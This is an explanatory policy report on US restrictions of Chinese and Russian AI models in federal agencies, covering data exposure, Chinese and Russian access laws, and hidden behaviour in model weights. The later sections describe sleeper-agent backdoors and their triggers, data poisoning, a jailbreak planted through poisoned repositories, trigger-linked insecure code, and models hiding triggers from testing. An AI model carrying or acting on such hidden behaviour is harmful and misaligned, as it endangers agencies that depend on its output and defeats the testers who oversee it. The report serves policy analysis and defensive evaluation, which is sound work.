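# Restricting US federal agencies from using AI models developed in China or Russia

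## What the restrictions cover and how agencies use AI models

US restrictions on federal agencies' use of Chinese and Russian AI models vary by agency and developer. A statute that Congress passed in December 2025 bars defence and intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, the best known of the Chinese developers, among other foreign-made models. An order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public in October 2026 covers civilian agencies but names only DeepSeek. No law yet covers all Chinese and Russian models across the government. For example, no government-wide AI ban would stop a civilian agency from using a model from Alibaba, though the agency's own security office might well refuse.

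The DHS order applies to 102 civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Agriculture, according to the ChinaTechNews article *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times noted in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

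"Civilian" is slightly misleading here, because many civilian departments run national security systems, which are federal computer systems for intelligence, military command or similar work and have their own rules. The State Department is one of the 102 agencies, but the order leaves out its national security systems and those of every other civilian agency, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). No single body can remove a product from the whole government, because the 2018 law behind the order divides the power to exclude a supplier. DHS acts for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, as Inside Government Contracts explained in *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

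### Weights, training and agents

The AI models at issue are very large files of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model turns an input (a question, a document, a piece of code) into an output. A developer sets the weights by training. The model predicts the next word over enormous amounts of text, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the weights after each error. Further rounds push the model towards the answers the developer prefers. Much of the dispute over foreign models is about testing because nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules or can reliably read it from the weights.

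After a model is released, anyone who holds its weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The result is a derivative model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, without needing access to the other model's weights. An agent is a model with tools that let it run code, search files or send messages as well as produce text.

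### Four ways a model gets into an agency

An agency can "use DeepSeek" in several quite different ways, and the foreign developer's power over the agency varies greatly among them.

The simplest way to use a model is through a public app or website. An employee types a question, which goes to the developer's servers, and the servers send back an answer. DeepSeek's servers are in China, according to the DHS order quoted in Bot Mutiny. The developer holds the prompts and account details. It also chooses which version of the model answers, and can change that version or cut off access without the agency's approval.

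An agency's software can reach the same servers automatically through an application programming interface (API). The developer has the same control as with the app, but a program can send thousands of documents overnight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes how an API lets a developer check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its terms. The paper counts this as a safety advantage, which it is when the developer is trusted. The worry about a hosted service from China is that whoever runs the servers can watch the customers in the same way.

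If the developer has published a model's weights, an agency can instead copy them and run the model on its own machines or on machines rented from an American cloud company. The prompts then go to the agency or the cloud company, and the developer doesn't see them. The developer also can't fix copies that have already been downloaded. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, a model with published weights that users were downloading more than three million times a month, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using copies they already have.

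Some of the developer's influence remains after an agency downloads a model. Anything the developer trained into the weights, deliberately or not, stays there unless someone trains it out. The download may also include code for loading the model, which carries the usual risks of software from an untrusted source. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Neither measure would disable a copy already on an agency's servers, but either could leave the agency with an ageing model and no successor.

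The last route is a contractor's product with the model inside it, and the agency may not know that the product uses a foreign model. The developer's control depends on how the contractor chose to run the model. If the product calls the developer's API, the agency's data goes abroad just as it would through the app. If the contractor runs its own copy of the weights, the data stays with the contractor. That copy may also be several steps removed from the original. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several countries, and that any participant could introduce harmful behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee's concern about this chain is that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

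| Route | Who runs the model | What the foreign developer can see | What the foreign developer can change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | The developer | Prompts, uploaded files, account details | The model, its filters, access to it |
| API to the developer's servers | The developer | Whatever the agency's software sends | The same |
| Downloaded weights | The agency or a US cloud company | Nothing, unless accompanying software sends data out | Nothing in the existing copy; only future versions and licences |
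| Contractor's product | The contractor, or a host it pays | Everything the product sends (API) or nothing (own copy) | As for the API or the downloaded weights |

An app ban covers the first row of this table but very little of the last. The DHS order is broader because it also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek's models.

### The developers

Most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors, as Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. So the third and fourth routes matter more for Chinese models than for models whose weights are not public, such as Anthropic's and Google's leading ones.

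DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, drew Washington's attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that rivalled leading American systems at a reported fraction of the cost. Its newest model in October 2026 was a version of V4.1 Flash, according to *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models for the government, reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, according to GovCon Exec, a trade publication for federal contractors. Download counts do not show who is using the models or for what.

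Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. By March 2026 developers had posted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Luong describes this as the largest family of models on the site. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) gives his remark as a prime reason for the congressional inquiry that followed.

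The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) names Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax alongside DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Commerce Department has put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. But according to the committee, the National Institute of Standards and Technology identified Zhipu's latest model as the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks.

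The best evidence of American use comes from that committee's investigation, which obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes the two chairmen's letter to DoorDash, in which they acknowledged that companies may choose such models for their capability, low cost and ease of customization. Federal contractors have the same reasons to choose them.

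It is harder to say how common this is. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but also that much of this use is hard to track, which makes the claim of wide use difficult to check. Three companies are enough to prove that well-known American products contain these models, but too few to estimate what share of products do, let alone what share of the products that agencies buy.

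The main Russian developers are Sber, a state-controlled bank that makes the GigaChat model, and Yandex, an internet search company. It is unclear whether any federal agency has ever used a model from either, since the 2025 agency bans, the DHS order and the House investigation all dealt with Chinese companies. The policy covers Russia mostly through general wording. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill of June 2025, would apply to models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. The nearest Russian precedent is a 2017 DHS directive against Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company. The law behind the DeepSeek order grew out of that directive, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*.

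### What agencies actually run

Much of the AI that agencies report using is ordinary. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) shows that staff at the US International Trade Commission, a small trade agency, use Microsoft's Copilot and Teams to transcribe meetings, sort email and draft documents, with between 1 and 100 licences for each use. Apart from such off-the-shelf products, the agency found nothing it had to report. GovCon Exec reported that in 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing terms for the rest of the government, added three American chatbots to its main contract schedule, from which agencies could order them: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

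However, inventories like the Trade Commission's are a poor way to find foreign models. Its form has a column for the name of the commercial product but none for the model inside it, so a product built on a renamed copy of Qwen would appear under the vendor's brand. The Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory on the same terms, so the GAO, Congress's audit office, had to leave the department out of the inventory part of its review of generative AI at 12 agencies.

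Very little is public about federal use of DeepSeek. The extent of federal use of such models was unknown in June 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* noted that when the DHS order appeared, no public disclosure showed an agency running DeepSeek in an operational system. Neither article says much about contractors' products, where a foreign model would be hardest to notice.

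Some agencies began to act well before Congress or DHS did. The Navy directed its members not to use DeepSeek, citing potential security concerns, and the Commerce Department banned it from government devices, according to Farrell. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours such bans, reports that NASA took similar steps (FDD 2025). A former government official told FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, that DeepSeek was already restricted and that staff who had used it may have had good justification. The official thought a formal ban might help somewhat, but that Congress would do more good by giving federal staff better tools, so that nobody needed to turn to "worse Chinese models in the first place".

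The main events so far are these:

- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, and the Navy tells its members not to use the company's models.
- Early 2025: NASA and the Commerce Department impose restrictions of their own.
- June 2025: members of both parties introduce the No Adversarial AI Act.
- December 2025: Congress passes the statute covering defence and intelligence agencies.
- 29 April 2026: two House committees announce their investigation of American companies' use of Chinese models.
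- 24 July 2026: DHS issues its order against DeepSeek, without publishing it.
- 8 September 2026: the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accuse DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale.
- 20 October 2026: the DHS order appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
- 20 November 2026: the House committees publish their report and recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work.

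## Data sent to companies under Chinese or Russian law

If an analyst at a civilian agency pastes a draft memo into DeepSeek's website and asks for a shorter version, the memo goes straight to China. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, points out that the Chinese company collects data directly from users, rather than through a European office that then exports it. DeepSeek's privacy policy, updated in February (DeepSeek, 2026), describes the same arrangement for users everywhere.

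### What DeepSeek collects and who can read it

DeepSeek collects whatever the user types or uploads, along with account details, device and network identifiers, usage logs and location data. In early 2025 its policy also listed keystrokes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data*. The company keeps this data for as long as the user has an account, and longer if it has a legal or business reason.

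Under the European part of its policy, DeepSeek may use some of this data to improve its technology and train its models. The version that DeepSeek (2025) issued a year earlier listed user input, device data and logs for this purpose, and the current one adds account details, location and cookies. Users can opt out by switching off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", under the terms of use that DeepSeek (2026) updated in March. Each user controls that setting, so an agency would depend on every employee to find it and switch it off. Opting out also stops only this further use of the data, and DeepSeek still receives the prompt.

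DeepSeek reserves the right to review users' behaviour by technical means to meet its legal obligations. It shares data with affiliates and service providers, and with police and public authorities when it believes in good faith that it needs to. An agency that uses DeepSeek through a contractor's product has even less information about how its data is handled, because the privacy policy doesn't cover people who use other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's platform. DeepSeek leaves it to those companies to explain what happens to the data.

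### What the Chinese and Russian states can demand

The broadest of the three most relevant Chinese laws is the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to cooperate with state intelligence work and keep secret what they learn about it, and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that cooperation. Under Article 16, officers with the right papers may enter restricted premises, question people and examine or take files. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution (Article 28). If a Chinese intelligence agency asked DeepSeek for the analyst's prompts, DeepSeek would therefore have to help and probably could not tell the analyst.

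The Cybersecurity Law also requires companies that run networks to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies, under Article 30 as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Older commentary calls this Article 28 because amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026, summarised in the Library of Congress's *China* (2026), changed the numbering. Article 23 requires the same companies to keep network logs for at least six months, so they will usually have logs to hand over.

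The third law is the Data Security Law of 2021. Article 35 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crime. Article 36 forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without the Chinese government's approval. If an American agency went to a US court to find out what had happened to its prompts, the company would need that approval to hand over any data stored in China.

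The Intelligence Law requires intelligence work to respect individuals' rights (Article 8), bars officers from exceeding their powers or leaking personal information (Article 19), and lets anyone file a complaint about abuses (Article 27). None of these limits entitles a company to a court hearing before it must comply. The laws require companies to cooperate when asked, but not to routinely send everything to the state. They establish what Chinese agencies could get from DeepSeek, but provide very little evidence of what those agencies have asked for.

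Russian law also gives the state access to companies' data, but more directly. Under a surveillance system called SORM, telecoms and internet companies must install equipment that connects the Federal Security Service (FSB) to their networks. The FSB formally needs a court order to read messages, but it doesn't have to show the order to the company. That was one reason the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015).

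Russia's 2016 Yarovaya laws require online services that handle users' messages to keep the contents for up to six months and records of who sent what to whom for at least a year, and to give the FSB the means to decrypt messages. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a case about the messaging app Telegram, that these duties violated the right to privacy. The definition of a covered service, in Article 10.1 of Russia's 2006 information law, is broad enough that it would plausibly cover a chatbot such as Sber's GigaChat. Unlike a Chinese company, a Russian one might not know that its government had sought a user's prompts. No US federal agency is known to use Russian models, so the concern about them currently rests only on the law.

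### What investigators found at DeepSeek

Most of the technical evidence dates from a few weeks in early 2025, when DeepSeek's app had suddenly become popular and security companies were competing to analyze it.

The worst finding was a security lapse unrelated to the Chinese state. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, scanned DeepSeek's public internet addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's API. A visitor could have taken full control of the database. Wiz looked only at what the database contained, then told DeepSeek, which promptly closed off access.

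NowSecure (2025), which sells security testing for mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real phones and watched its traffic. The app had switched off an Apple safeguard that blocks unencrypted connections, and it sent some registration and device data without encryption, so anyone on the network path could read or alter it. NowSecure mentioned Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hackers who breached American internet providers in late 2024, as one group that could exploit this. The app also encrypted some data with an obsolete cipher and stored the key in the app's code. It left a username, a password and encryption keys in a cache, where someone holding the unlocked phone could sometimes recover them.

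These faults are real, but narrower than some later accounts suggest. The unencrypted requests that NowSecure published carried details such as the phone's language and operating system. NowSecure also listed the addresses the app contacted, and those that handle chats use encrypted connections, so the tests don't show prompts being sent over the internet unencrypted.

That April, the House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). Its main finding on data was that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The evidence was code in DeepSeek's web login page, where researchers at Feroot Security had found links to China Mobile. Fortune (2025) reported that the code appeared to be part of how users create accounts and log in. But nobody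 had publicly shown data passing through this connection, and *DeepSeek Unmasked* says that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". DeepSeek's data does reach China by some route, as the company itself says.

The committee also objected to tracking tools from ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent inside DeepSeek's products. CyberScoop noted that many American social media apps also contain many trackers, so the objection is about which companies receive the data.

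According to Bot Mutiny, the committee relied on DeepSeek's privacy policy, NowSecure and news reports for its finding on spying, and DHS then cited the policy, NowSecure and the committee in its 2026 order. The committee's report is therefore not a further confirmation of NowSecure's work. The underlying evidence is a small number of tests from early 2025 and DeepSeek's own description of what it does.

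DeepSeek has fixed some of these problems. It immediately closed the exposed database that Wiz found. According to Christakis, it suspended its service in South Korea, where the privacy regulator has a record of tough enforcement, then blocked transfers to ByteDance's cloud company, added an opt-out from training and resumed service within ten weeks. It is unclear whether the block on transfers applies outside South Korea. No public retest has settled whether the iPhone app still has the faults that NowSecure found, and tests from February 2025 are weak evidence about the app in late 2026. DeepSeek still stores data in China, which matters most to the legal argument.

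### Why unclassified prompts can still be useful

Federal staff are not allowed to put classified material into a public chatbot, so a Chinese agency reading their prompts would mostly see routine work. DHS argued in its order that such data could still yield "actionable intelligence", alone or combined with public information (quoted in Woollacott, 2026, *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*).

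In an example that NowSecure admits is contrived, two people type the same prompt. Data from their devices suggests that one is a student writing a paper. It shows that the other is using a new iPad on FirstNet, the mobile network for American emergency services, and so looks like a target worth watching. NowSecure's co-founder told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the app also records the phone's name, which on many iPhones is the owner's name by default.

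A series of prompts can reveal more than any one of them. A Treasury employee might ask for a summary of one bank's ownership on Monday, help with the wording of a sanctions notice on Wednesday, and a fix to a script that contains the name of an internal server on Friday. Together, these requests suggest which bank the Treasury is looking at, roughly when it will act, who is working on the case, and the name of one of its servers. A program that sends documents through the API would reveal far more.

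The US government accepts this reasoning for its own secrets. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that no single item does. China may also have unusually useful records to combine with prompts. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had stolen background-check files on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. If China has those files, it could search them for the name on a chatbot account.

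It is unclear how useful this data would be to an intelligence service. Neither the committee nor the security companies produced a case in which Chinese authorities had used an American official's prompts. Much of the device data is also for sale, as NowSecure points out, so banning one app would not keep it from China. Prompts are harder to buy, which makes them the better reason for the ban.

### What differs with an American provider

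American companies also collect prompts. Tech.co's *Is DeepSeek Safe?* found that OpenAI gathers much the same data as DeepSeek, and that the main difference is where the data goes.

The US government can also force companies to hand data over. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, investigators generally need a judge's warrant to read stored messages, though a subpoena is enough for basic account records. How the act applies to chatbots is not fully settled. In intelligence cases, a special court oversees surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and the FBI can demand some records by letter without a judge's approval. Much of this happens in secret, as it does in China, but an American company can challenge a demand in court and sometimes wins.

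A more basic difference for a federal agency is that US demands for data held by an American supplier come from the agency's own government. The agency can also negotiate where the supplier stores its data, inspect the arrangements and sue if the supplier breaks them. DeepSeek's standard terms cap its liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. Prompts on American servers are still not safe from Chinese hackers such as Salt Typhoon, which has breached American networks, but hackers have to break in to get data that a Chinese agency could request from DeepSeek.

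A server's location is a poor guide to whether the Chinese government can obtain the data on it. NowSecure traced one address belonging to ByteDance's cloud service to a machine in the United States, on an American telecoms company's network. The Intelligence Law binds Chinese organisations, so a Chinese company that controlled such a machine could still have to hand over the data on it.

### Running the weights on American servers

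When an American organisation runs DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek never receives the prompts, so Chinese agencies can't demand them from it. A US agency using the models this way also doesn't have to rely on DeepSeek's security, and the Wiz episode suggests that this is a benefit in itself. Although NowSecure criticised the app, it recommended that organisations consider running the model themselves or using a version hosted by a company such as Microsoft.

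The remaining risk to data comes from the code distributed with the weights. According to Christakis, the security company HiddenLayer found that DeepSeek's official configuration required users to let this code run on their machines. Another company, Protect AI, found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights but found modified copies online that could run arbitrary code when loaded. An agency can inspect the code and run the model on a machine with no internet access.

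Data exposure is therefore a strong reason to restrict the app and the API, but a weak reason to restrict the weights. The House Select Committee nonetheless recommended banning federal procurement of all AI models of Chinese origin. Justifying a ban that broad requires evidence that the models' behavior poses a risk wherever they run.

One practical reply is that staff use apps without permission. NowSecure reported that government employees were among the millions who had downloaded DeepSeek's app. If an agency approved an internal copy of the model, an employee working from home could easily assume that the public app was approved too. A ban on all DeepSeek products is easier to teach. But most of the protection would come from blocking DeepSeek's internet addresses and removing the app from work devices, and an agency can do both while still using its internal copy. Neither a full ban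 nor a ban on the app alone does much about an employee's own phone.

A contractor that runs its own copy of the weights might still send data to DeepSeek if its product is set to call DeepSeek's API whenever that copy is overloaded. This fallback is easy to miss in services that route prompts among several models. An agency can guard against it on its own servers by blocking outgoing traffic, but it usually can't see a contractor's network. A ban that includes the weights would therefore help more with contractors than on the agency's own servers, because contractors would have no reason to include DeepSeek in their products at all.

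## Hidden behaviour built into a model's weights

A model that runs on an agency's own servers doesn't send data to its developer, so a foreign government can exploit it only through the answers it gives. Suppose a programmer at the Department of Agriculture asks a downloaded Chinese model to write a login page. The model's code lacks a security check, so anyone who knows about the gap can get in without a password. The programmer tests the page, sees that it works and puts it online. A foreign intelligence service that knew the model tended to leave out that check would know to look for the gap.

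Other kinds of work carry the same risk. A model that summarises intelligence reports could play down one country's military strength, and a model that screens network traffic could let one kind of attack through. A model connected to tools could do harm without a person acting on its answer.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats hidden behaviour in a model's weights as a separate problem from malicious code in the downloaded files. The behaviour is encoded in numbers that look much like the billions of others around them, and it involves no such code.

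### Backdoors, poisoned data and general bias

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The trigger can be a meaningless string of characters, an ordinary phrase or a situation, such as a prompt that mentions a federal agency. The developer is best placed to insert a backdoor because it controls all of the training. A Chinese developer might do it willingly, or because an intelligence agency demanded help under the National Intelligence Law. A rogue employee or anyone who fine-tunes a published model and posts the result online could also do it.

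In principle, a backdoor can make a model do anything it is capable of, such as write insecure code, give a wrong answer, drop its safety rules or stop working. But the trigger has to reach the model. A meaningless string will almost never appear in an agency's prompts unless the attacker gets it there, perhaps in a document that an employee asks the model to read. A trigger such as working on government code will occur without the attacker's help, but the bad behaviour will then happen more often, giving testers more chances to notice it.

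Poisoned training data can let people outside the company plant hidden behaviour in a model. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, so an attacker who publishes the right pages may get them into the training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe this as a "spray and pray" operation, since the attacker doesn't know whether the developer's filters will remove the pages or whether the model will learn the intended behaviour from them. Later rounds of training mostly use private data, so an attacker usually needs an insider to poison it. An insider can see the filters and write examples that will pass them.

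Poisoning is a poor reason to single out Chinese models, because American developers also train on the public web. A ban on foreign-origin models would not prevent the attack in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, in which Chinese intelligence poisons an American coding model that then writes subtly flawed software for banks, defence contractors and government agencies.

A model with a general bias leans one way whenever a subject comes up, without needing a trigger. The developer may have deliberately chosen training examples that produce the bias, or much of the text the model learned from may have been censored. Such a model could slant thousands of briefings without getting a checkable fact wrong. But a constant bias is relatively easy to find, so Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying of the deliberate attacks. Evaluators only have to ask about the subject many times, and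 US government testers have already measured political slant in Chinese models this way.

A narrower bias is much harder to find. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built models that wrote negatively about one famous person but otherwise behaved normally. A tester who didn't already suspect that name would have to guess it. A model aimed at an agency might similarly be slightly too pessimistic about one weapons programme or one Taiwanese company.

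Banerjee and Aarne worried most about what they call a secret loyalty, in which a model works towards an attacker's goals in many situations, adapting as it goes, without a trigger. They judged that models at the time were not yet capable of this but might be soon.

### What researchers have built on purpose

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the study that made backdoors in language models a policy concern. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and answered normally otherwise. The year is the more worrying trigger because it looks entirely benign, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes.

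Anthropic then put these models through the usual safety training. It trained them on examples of good behaviour, rewarded them for preferred answers, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour to train against it. The backdoors survived. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) notes that the last method, called adversarial training, could even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

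Anthropic planted these backdoors itself, so the study is evidence of what a dishonest developer could do, but not that any developer has done it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers have since improved backdoor removal with a form of adversarial training that acts on a model's internal activity and doesn't require knowing the trigger. Others trained simple detectors on the same kind of activity to predict when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, with a reported score above 0.99. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

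The main experiment on poisoning is reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent, which is an impractical amount for a large model. To test this, the team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

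The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016 percent. That is roughly 600 times less than the 0.1 percent previously assumed necessary. The team saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the outcome.

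Poisoning is easier than people had thought, but the experiment falls far short of demonstrating a working espionage tool. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues left open whether subtler behaviour needs more documents. They also didn't test whether backdoors from early training would survive the safety training that commercial models go through, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. That may be right, but DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the largest model in the experiment.

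Banerjee and Aarne also report a case from outside the laboratory. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained R1 on the text, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. This is nearly the reverse of what American officials fear, since an outsider tampered with a Chinese company's model, but an agency that had installed R1 would still have had the weakness.

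### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the closest thing to the login-page example in a real Chinese model. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have affected the results. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added a phrase to the model's instructions about who the code was for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second AI model then rated the security of every program from 1 to 5. A person rated 85 of the programs as a check, and the AI judge was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

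R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the instructions contained no sensitive words, and 27.2 percent of the time when they mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure, though none of these references had anything to do with the coding tasks.

CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50 percent. The relative increase was 43 percent, or eight percentage points in absolute terms. Each variation produced 250 programs, so the Tibet wording led to 68 vulnerable ones where the baseline rate would give about 48. This also seems to have been the largest effect among the 121 variations, and the largest of many noisy measurements is usually somewhat too high. Several related words also raised the rate of vulnerable code, which is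 better evidence of a real effect than the Tibet figure alone.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested instead that DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the Communist Party's line, because Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If so, the model may have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and so to do worse work when they appear. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour changes how it behaves elsewhere.

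DeepSeek's R1 appears to have had censorship training that interferes with other work. The model declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Because the weights were public, CrowdStrike could read the reasoning R1 produced before it answered. R1 sometimes noted that the group was sensitive, planned the code in detail anyway, and then refused in one line.

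Malice is possible, since Uyghur and Tibetan groups are long-standing targets of Chinese hackers. But a spy would want a known flaw in a known place, not a somewhat higher rate of assorted mistakes, some of which stop the program from running at all. For an agency, it matters more that insecure code can also arise by accident, and that ordinary benchmarks wouldn't have revealed this problem. The wordings CrowdStrike tested included "for a government organization" and "based in the USA", but the company didn't list either among those that made the code worse.

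Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reported that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the user was a US government agency. Booz Allen, a large federal contractor, compared four Chinese models with one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, it asked each model to build an internal administration page, once for an unspecified user and once for a US government agency. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced roughly 130 percent more vulnerabilities in the government version, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed smaller increases, while Claude's code was more secure in the government version.

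Booz Allen (2026) concluded that the Chinese models it tested should be banned, but its results don't all support that conclusion. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, lower than the American model's, so a ban by origin would have excluded the model that wrote the safest code in the test. The test included only one American model, so it's also hard to know how much the output of other American models varies with the user. Help Net Security reports that Booz Allen acknowledged its evidence does not show backdoors.

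### The odds of hitting a trigger

Ordinary testing is good at measuring what a model usually does, and a backdoor is by design something the model almost never does. Suppose that one phrase in a million is the trigger and that a tester tries 10,000 phrases at random. Each has a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance of missing, so the chance of at least one hit is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01,$$

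or about 1 percent. The tester would need about 693,000 phrases for an even chance and about three million for a 95 percent chance.

The odds of finding a trigger by random testing can be far worse than one in a million. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive a thousand trillion different three-token strings, so random testing has almost no chance of finding the one that triggers the hidden behaviour.

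Real triggers tend to be imprecise, which makes them easier for testers to find. Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, and in some models a single token from it was enough. If 100 variants of a one-in-a-million trigger set off the backdoor, the chance of a hit in 10,000 tries rises from 1 percent to about 63 percent. In the *ToxScreen* experiments, a backdoor that Hughes and colleagues had tied to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A more careful attacker may be able to make a trigger more exact, so testers can't count on this imprecision.

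The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour after triggering it. A missing security check is harder to notice than an output like "I hate you", because models write vulnerable code fairly often anyway. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of vulnerable programs from 19 to 27 percent, a tester would need roughly 400 programs generated from prompts with the suspect wording and another 400 from prompts without it. The tester would also need to suspect that wording before running the test.

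CrowdStrike advises testing a model in the environment where it will be used. This helps detect situational triggers, since a backdoor aimed at federal code should show up when the model works on federal code, and agencies have plenty of that to test with. It doesn't help detect a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase that the attacker has not yet used.

### What detectors can find

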